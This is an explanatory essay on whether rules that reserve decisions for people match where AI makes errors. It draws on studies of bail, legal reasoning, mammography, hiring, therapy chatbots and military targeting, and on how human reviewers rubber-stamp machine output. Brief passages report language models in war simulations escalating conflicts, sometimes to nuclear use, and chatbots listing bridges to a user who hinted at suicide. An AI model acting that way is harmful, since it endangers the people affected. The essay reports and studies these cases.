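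When AI passes fewer cases to people, they also have more time for each one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) estimates that dividing eye scans between AI and doctors in this way would lower the error rate to about 3.5%, compared with 4% for AI alone and 5.5% for doctors alone. The AI made no errors on roughly 40% of the scans, so even a hospital that considered an AI's error much worse than a doctor's could delegate many scans, if it could identify in advance the ones the AI would get right.

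The system doesn't have to recognize every hard case. In the invented example, suppose it passes 70% of the unusual cases to people, along with 10% of the routine ones by mistake. People would then decide 220 cases, and the total would be 65.4 errors, fewer than the 78 from reserving everything. But this assumes that the unusual cases it fails to recognize are no harder for it than the others, when they may well be the ones where it is confidently wrong.

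A person's error rate can also depend on which cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems pass on a disproportionate share of rare types. They then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for people who saw 90% smooth galaxies. The second group may have come to doubt their answers after giving the same one repeatedly. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, so professionals might do better. Still, a test on an ordinary mix of cases could overestimate how well people handle the ones AI passes on.

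People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their system uses an expert's recent record to decide whether to give them the next case. It did better than standard methods, although they tested it only with simulated experts.

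A rule written by category, such as "a clinician must review every refusal," can't adjust to a tired clinician or an easy case. But a patient can tell whether it applies to her, and an inspector can check whether the insurer followed it. With learning to defer, whether a person reviews her case would depend on a score she may never see. The organization also sets the share of cases that the software decides alone. An insurer could raise that share from 90% to 99% without changing its written policy, and its clinicians would then review one-tenth as many cases.

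## Do the decisions kept for people match where AI errs?

Researchers have compared AI with people most carefully in bail hearings, breast cancer screening and job interviews. There is much less public evidence on war. If the aim is to give each decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes, some existing rules keep too many decisions for people and others keep too few. A few rules serve purposes that have little to do with accuracy.

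### Predicting misconduct before trial

American bail hearings suit such comparisons because the judge has a narrow task, which is to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used past cases to simulate what would have happened if software had chosen whom to release. It estimated that the software could have cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime, and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail could have fallen too. The judges seemed to err mainly by treating uninformative details as informative. But this was a simulation, and no court had handed its bail decisions to the software.

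Many judges see a recommendation from software and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether overrides help, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the software in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

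A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes from the results of judges who released more people. Without that step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the software.

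On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override it. The 10% who beat the software also made fairer decisions.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to dramatic cases, becoming more likely to jail other low-risk defendants after hearing that one defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

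If the only aim is to prevent misconduct, giving every judge in this city the final say on bail leaves too many decisions to people. Judges elsewhere may add more. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included details that the software ignored, such as signs of mental illness, and the better judges seem to have used such information well. But the judges typically asked defendants no questions, so they had little chance to learn more.

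A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases, in about half of which the judge saw a tool's recommendation based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Seeing it made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% with it. Following the tool's recommendation in every case would have raised the rate to about 36%, and more people would have faced bail needlessly, particularly non-white defendants. There was no clear sign that this would have reduced the number of people who were released and then got into trouble.

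The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, the facts the tool used and asked it to decide. It was too harsh as well. That is little evidence of how current models would do, since Llama 3 is old and weak by comparison and had only a dozen facts about each person.

These studies conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and her colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well judges and software rank defendants by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on how much risk the county will tolerate. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often if someone sets the threshold too low.

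Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. In Wisconsin, the judge was clearly preferable if a needless bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Many people would say the violent crime is more than three times as bad, and at those weights the data don't clearly favor either. For missed court dates, the judge was preferable if a needless order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

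Together, the bail studies make a stronger case for having people set the threshold than for having them make each prediction. Courts have mostly shown judges a score and left them to weigh it, rather than separating the two tasks. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

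### Applying the law

Courts also keep legal reasoning for judges, and language models have become very good at some of it. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran, a law professor and an independent researcher, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The earlier experiment varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal.

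The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal. The judges were still more likely to rule for the defendant when he was remorseful, and they gave precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored his character, much as a group of law students had.

Posner and Saran (2026) chose a more ordinary dispute for *Silicon Formalism* because war crimes appeals are unusual. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving. Under Nebraska law she can collect $750,000 for pain and suffering, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. Some judges were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where the answer depends on where the accident happened. The others were told to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.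 In this experiment, that meant the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Only some older models did worse than the judges, and the difference was small.

The judges knew that the case was hypothetical, and they had only 50 minutes. Some may also have departed from the usual answer because South Dakota's looser standard gives them the freedom to, in which case they weren't mistaken. But that freedom can explain only part of the result. If half of the judges worked under each state's law and every Wyoming judge was right, only about 4% of the South Dakota judges could have been right. It is hard to believe that almost all of the others had good reasons to reject the usual answer.

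Posner and Saran raise a more basic objection to calling these departures errors. Legal realists argue that judges bend the law for moral and practical reasons, and that this helps the law develop and maintains public acceptance of it. On that view, a machine that always follows the rules would be a worse judge. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also follow rules strictly and asked whether his listeners would want them to be judges.

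The realist defense is stronger for the war crimes appeal, where the judges at least responded to something people care about. In the car accident case, the experimenters also varied which side deserved more sympathy, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer, but this made no difference to the judges. They departed from the law without any visible gain in fairness. Courts also already trust recent law students with much of this work, since many judges hire them as clerks.

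For disputes with a clear legal answer, then, rules such as Gujarat's and Quebec's probably reserve too much if the aim is to apply the law correctly. The English guidance of 2025 advised against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots didn't reason convincingly, but that reason is much weaker now. Models are harder to assess when the law is unclear, because there is often no agreed answer to score them against. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models aren't yet fit for judges' chambers, in response to scholars who ask chatbots what a disputed word in a contract or statute means. Posner and Saran also cite a test that asked older models which side should win a hypothetical dispute. Some changed up to half of their answers when asked again.

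### Reading mammograms

Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest test of a medical rule for which decisions to keep for people, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

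Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI is no worse, and it did, but that does not establish the headline claim of a 12% cut.

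Other results favor AI more clearly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 29% more cancers with AI and had 44% less reading to do. False alarms did not increase. epocrates reports that radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, whether or not they used AI.

If every scan had two readings before, the 44% cut in work means that a single radiologist read nearly nine in ten of the scans in the AI group. For those scans, requiring a second human reader appears to reserve too much for people.

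The trial doesn't show that software could replace the remaining radiologist, since a person still read every scan. American law already requires only one reader, so MASAI provides little evidence about whether that requirement matches where AI errs. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the highlighted areas.

Advice from AI doesn't reliably make radiologists more accurate. Angelova and colleagues summarize an experiment by Agarwal and others in which showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. A hospital with a good radiologist and a good model can therefore gain little by combining them.

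The evidence on what doctors add by departing from written guidelines is mixed. In one study that Angelova and her colleagues cite, most departures from the guidelines for a common heart rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when a guideline was wrong for them.

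No comparable trial covers insurance refusals, although American states regulate them more closely than almost any other medical decision. Insurers don't routinely publish how often their software would wrongly refuse care and how often their clinicians do, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether clinicians make fewer of these mistakes.

### Talking to a client

Illinois doesn't let therapists use AI to conduct therapeutic conversations, and the evidence on chatbots supports some parts of that rule better than others. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Those who used it improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger.

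The trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it can't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. Other researchers have found serious failures in chatbots without that kind of supervision. In one test, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots missed the hint of suicide and listed bridges.

Both findings suggest that the setting matters as much as the software. Illinois may keep too much for people when it stops a therapist from supervising a tested chatbot for a client who would otherwise wait months for help. It may also keep too little if its law doesn't cover the general-purpose chatbots people already confide in.

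### Interviewing and rejecting applicants

In the largest hiring experiment, AI conducted some of the interviews, but people made the hiring decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview along with a standardized test and decided whether to make an offer.

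The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. It did slightly better on most measures:

| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that were comprehensive | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Recruiters may have made more offers only because they became more generous. They scored applicants higher if the AI had interviewed them, mostly by giving average ratings to people they might otherwise have rated as poor. But the extra hires seem to have been sound. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the hired workers were no less productive.

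They suggest that the AI's advantage was consistency. When a firm has many interviewers, some skip topics or phrase questions badly, so the quality of the information varies. The AI covered the required topics more consistently but still adapted its follow-up questions to the applicant.

The AI interviews had problems too. About 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. Applicants elsewhere might be less willing to complete an AI interview. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), employers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the Philippine results come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position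 with the firm after the study ended.

Few hiring laws reserve the interview for a person, but employers that insist on a human interviewer for entry-level jobs may be keeping too much from AI. Software made no hiring decisions in the experiment, so the results don't show that it should. There is some evidence that managers' discretion at that stage can make hiring worse. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode the results of a job test ended up with worse employees.

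Rejections at the screening stage are different because employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers can still check whether the software treats groups alike. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's 2026 audit of a partly automated public employment service, which covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. The system appeared to treat groups equally overall, but breaking the records down by salary, age and combinations of characteristics revealed disparities.

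An average can hide such a problem. Suppose a system considers 100 men and 100 women for well-paid jobs and recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. For badly paid jobs, it considers the same numbers and recommends 40 men and 60 women. It recommends 100 of each in total, so an auditor who looks only at the totals will find equality, even though women's chances of being recommended for the well-paid jobs are only two-thirds of men's. New York City's required audits cover race and gender but don't have to separate jobs by pay.

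These audits don't show that recruiters would be fairer. People also discriminate, and the AI interviewer in the Philippines drew fewer complaints of discrimination than the human interviewers did. But when an employer promises that a person will make the final decision, people control the step where managers' discretion may lower the quality of hires, while software handles the step where mistakes are hardest to see. That promise probably leaves too little to people when nobody ever checks the software's rejections.

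### Choosing targets

Nobody has published a randomized trial of AI in targeting, and most of what the public knows comes from journalists. The most important case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing at least 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

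AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. Bloomberg also described an internal Pentagon review, which the department has not released. The newsletter post *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. The post's headline goes further than the officials did, since they listed reliance on AI as one of four causes.

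David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but his belief is not a published finding. The public doesn't know what Maven showed its users, what they checked or how long they had. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility.

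It is also unclear whether people would have avoided the mistake without AI. Analysts working from an old image of a building can reach the same wrong conclusion as software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. AI could still have made the mistake in Minab more likely by producing targets faster than the remaining staff could check them.

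If the reports are accurate, the American rules reserved too little for people. Directive 3000.09 requires no senior review for a Tomahawk aimed at a fixed location or for software at headquarters that recommends targets. A person could approve the strike, as Petraeus believes someone did, without anyone confirming that the building was still what the file described. That check was the step most worth reserving for people, or at least requiring.

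US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. This could work, because software can compare a new satellite image with an old file far faster than an analyst can. It would help much less if the software checked a target against the same outdated database the target came from.

A longer record from Somalia is also inconclusive. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early American use of Maven there. Harm to civilians increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This weakens claims that AI has already made targeting safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

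Researchers can test models on decisions about war only in simulations. In 2024, a group in the United States had several language models play the leaders of invented countries. The models tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and both people and models may take risks in a game that they would avoid in a real crisis. The results are a reason for caution about delegating such decisions, but they can't show how often a current model would be wrong.

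### What a reserved decision costs

Some decisions have no error rate to compare, such as the length of a prison sentence or the outcome of a legal dispute in which both sides have an equally good case. In his lecture, Posner compared deciding such disputes to flipping a coin, and said he would want a person to do it so that others could argue with the result.

He also doubted that the reasons an AI gives are what led to its decision. This is a fair worry, although he described a similar gap between the reasons judges publish and how they decide. His preference for a person in close cases doesn't depend on who explains better, because people can hold a judge to account through appeals, public criticism and the appointment of her successors, and they have no settled way to do this with a model.

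Evidence about accuracy is still useful when a rule has another purpose, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by following the rule. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released about 83% of defendants, or some 31,400 cases over three and a half years. If their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 750 more of those cases ended in a missed court date or a new arrest than if the software had chosen the same number of people to release. A city could reasonably accept those additional cases so that a person decides who goes to jail. But when hearings last less than five minutes and the decision is usually made beforehand, defendants get little of what a human judge is supposed to offer them.

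## Do the people who keep the decision really make it?

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city often made poor choices when they overrode their software, but the decisions were clearly theirs. Some other people with the final say approve almost everything a machine proposes, and a rule that reserves the decision for them may change little except whose name is on it.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most such rules don't work. He collected 41 laws, bills, official guides, court rulings and similar documents, and sorted them by what they ask of people:

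| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Almost any human involvement satisfies it |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, the *Loomis* ruling | People tend to override software in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Guidance from Britain's ICO | Its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

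None of the seven documents in the last row defined "meaningful" precisely. They suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh other evidence. The ICO has since described more exactly what a recruiter has to do, so the complaint about definitions is now weaker.

Green's evidence that people can't do these things is harder to answer. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. A judge can therefore reject a score and still give risk more weight because she saw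 it.

Green also points out that an agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, yet then asks the same staff to spot the software's mistakes.

He also charges that human oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. An agency can adopt software it doesn't fully trust because a person will check the results, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly incorrect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators shouldn't have arrested someone on a lead that is nearly always false, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving them such a tool.

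It is harder to show that governments would have rejected these tools without a promise of human oversight. The best evidence is in rulings like *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about risk scores but allowed them, relying on judges to use their discretion.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is close to a direct test of rules that give a person the final decision. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers.

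| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures in the last two rows are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. AI helped people considerably, but on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

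The −0.35 is less certain than the +0.53 because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of their AI agents' work. Still, the 2026 analysis agrees with the earlier one, and the two share almost no studies.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one experiment, which used the same screen layout and the same kind of participants for both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and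 people with AI 90%.

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the software is wrong.

A little algebra shows why the same reviewer can help with a weak tool and do harm with a strong one. If the tool errs at rate *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *s* of its errors but wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct answers, the error rate after review is

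*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI tool's errors but reverses 3% of its correct answers will cut a 20% error rate to 12.4%. If the tool errs 5% of the time, she will raise the rate to about 5.4%, and if it errs 1% of the time, to about 3.5%. As the tool improves, she has to become much more careful about disagreeing with it, or her overrides will do more harm than good.

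Doctors can err by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 randomized trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access evidently made their own diagnoses, but they would probably have scored higher if they had relied on the model more.

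### When the advice is wrong

A researcher can test who is really deciding by changing the recommendation, keeping the case the same and seeing whether the decision changes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men.

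The University of Washington (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that when the AI favored one race, the participants chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time.

The participants had no strong reason to disagree with the recommendations, since the candidates were equally good. That may make the result look worse than it is, because people might resist a recommendation to hire someone plainly unqualified. But close calls between good candidates are common in hiring, and bias there is easy to miss because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

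*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists had clearer grounds to disagree. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

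| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right and the very experienced readers about 71%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers did little better than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion without looking at the images.

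The experiment was designed to win people's trust and then mislead them, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would be a poor one. It also compared right suggestions only with wrong ones, so it had no baseline of decisions made without a suggestion. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did have that baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Junior trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to verify.

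Knowing something about AI doesn't necessarily help. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an imagined national security task that involved identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, relying on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could lead staff who distrust AI to trust it too much.

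### 1.2 seconds per refusal

Before they passed laws about AI, many American states already required a doctor to review an insurer's decision to refuse a claim on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna met that requirement. Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for refusal, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor who used to work there said that a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

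Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed roughly 60 doctors working full time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The second point is partly fair, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. Neither point explains what the doctors contributed.

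The software was simple, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed it, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Many of the refusals may well have been correct under patients' policies, but the doctors couldn't have known which, because they hadn't looked. The law reserved the decision for doctors, but in this case a list determined the outcome.

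### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. According to their account, summarized in Meyer (2024), *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Lavender's list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. Intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate, but they spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

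The 20-second figure comes from one source describing their own practice. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army didn't require officers to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence, and staff often served as a "rubber stamp".

If 90% accuracy means that a tenth of the names were wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who weren't militants. Checking that a target was male could catch only the women among them. Spending longer on that check wouldn't have helped a man whom Lavender had misidentified.

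The IDF, Israel's armed forces, replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

All of +972's sources were anonymous, and Meyer notes that *Fortune* could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. But a directive isn't evidence of what officers did under pressure, and Cigna's doctors also worked under rules that required a real review.

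### Two withdrawn court orders

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that staff had prepared with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, among other errors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

According to New Jersey judge Julien Neals (2025), a law school intern in his court used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case, although Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting. The court then published an early draft that had skipped its usual checks. In Mississippi, a clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, and that draft went out unchecked too. In a letter, the judge in that case attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight"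 (Wingate, 2025).

Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before the court issued it in his name. Each either missed errors that opposing lawyers noticed or hadn't read the order, in which case it was not really his decision, whatever software his staff had used. A ban on AI didn't prevent the problem in New Jersey, but requiring judges to read every order before signing it might have prevented both faulty orders.

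By the judges' accounts, nobody carried out the review in these cases, so they apparently differ from the mammogram experiment, where the reviewers deferred to the AI.

### Why reviewers defer

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. A ProPublica follow-up, reprinted by the campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, who had reviewed cases for the company, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job in that time.

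Careful checking is also unrewarding when the software is usually right. If a tool errs in 1% of cases and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer works nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one error. Managers can see how many cases she finished but may never learn about the error she caught. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that in offices with productivity targets, relying on the machine becomes rational.

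More time would do little to help a reviewer who has only the machine's output, because she could still only agree with it or guess. Cigna's doctors didn't see patient records, and former employees said the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

Disagreeing with the software can also be harder than agreeing. A reviewer can often accept a recommendation with a click, while an override may require a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Green lists such requirements among the safeguards that researchers should test. They might prevent careless overrides, but they would also discourage some good ones. The reviewer may also fear blame, because a mistake she makes by overriding the software looks worse than one she makes by following it.

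### Responsibility and appeal

Defenders of human review can reply that it is meant both to catch errors and to make someone answer for the decision. The two judges answered for their orders in ways Perplexity could not have. They explained themselves to Congress, withdrew the orders and changed how their chambers work. In the Mississippi case, the state has since asked an appeals court to send the dispute to a different judge, the Star-Herald reports.

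People who sign a decision can fairly be held responsible for it only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. The Cigna director who signed 121,000 refusals could be named and criticized, but she hadn't designed the list or the process, and the executives who had were harder for patients to find. The strongest part of Green's critique is that a rule meant to make someone responsible can put the blame on the person with the least control.

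Human review has a better record on appeal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no *previously* documented deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This reviewer had one case to consider, the full record, and no employer that stood to save money.

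That took seven months from the date of the test. According to an internal document that ProPublica obtained, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals of this kind. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, 95% of the refusals would stand, including any that were wrong. The errors in the two court orders came to light quickly because each case had opposing lawyers with a reason to read closely. Someone on a list of military targets cannot appeal, so any useful review has to happen before the strike.

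### When review works

People add most when they know something relevant that the software doesn't, as the better bail judges apparently did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a tool that predicts which children are likely to be removed from their homes. Green cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He treats this as an exception, but it shows that people can sometimes correct the software.

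Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer can improve the results, according to experiments Green cites. But this uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, which is probably why few organizations do it.

Dividing the work may be more practical. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it fits the results of the Swedish breast screening trial, in which software sorted the scans for radiologists.

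Explanations from AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more from AI that explained its answers, possibly because language models explain their answers better than older software did. A Stanford analysis that Spatola cites suggests that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from language models after training in how to use them.

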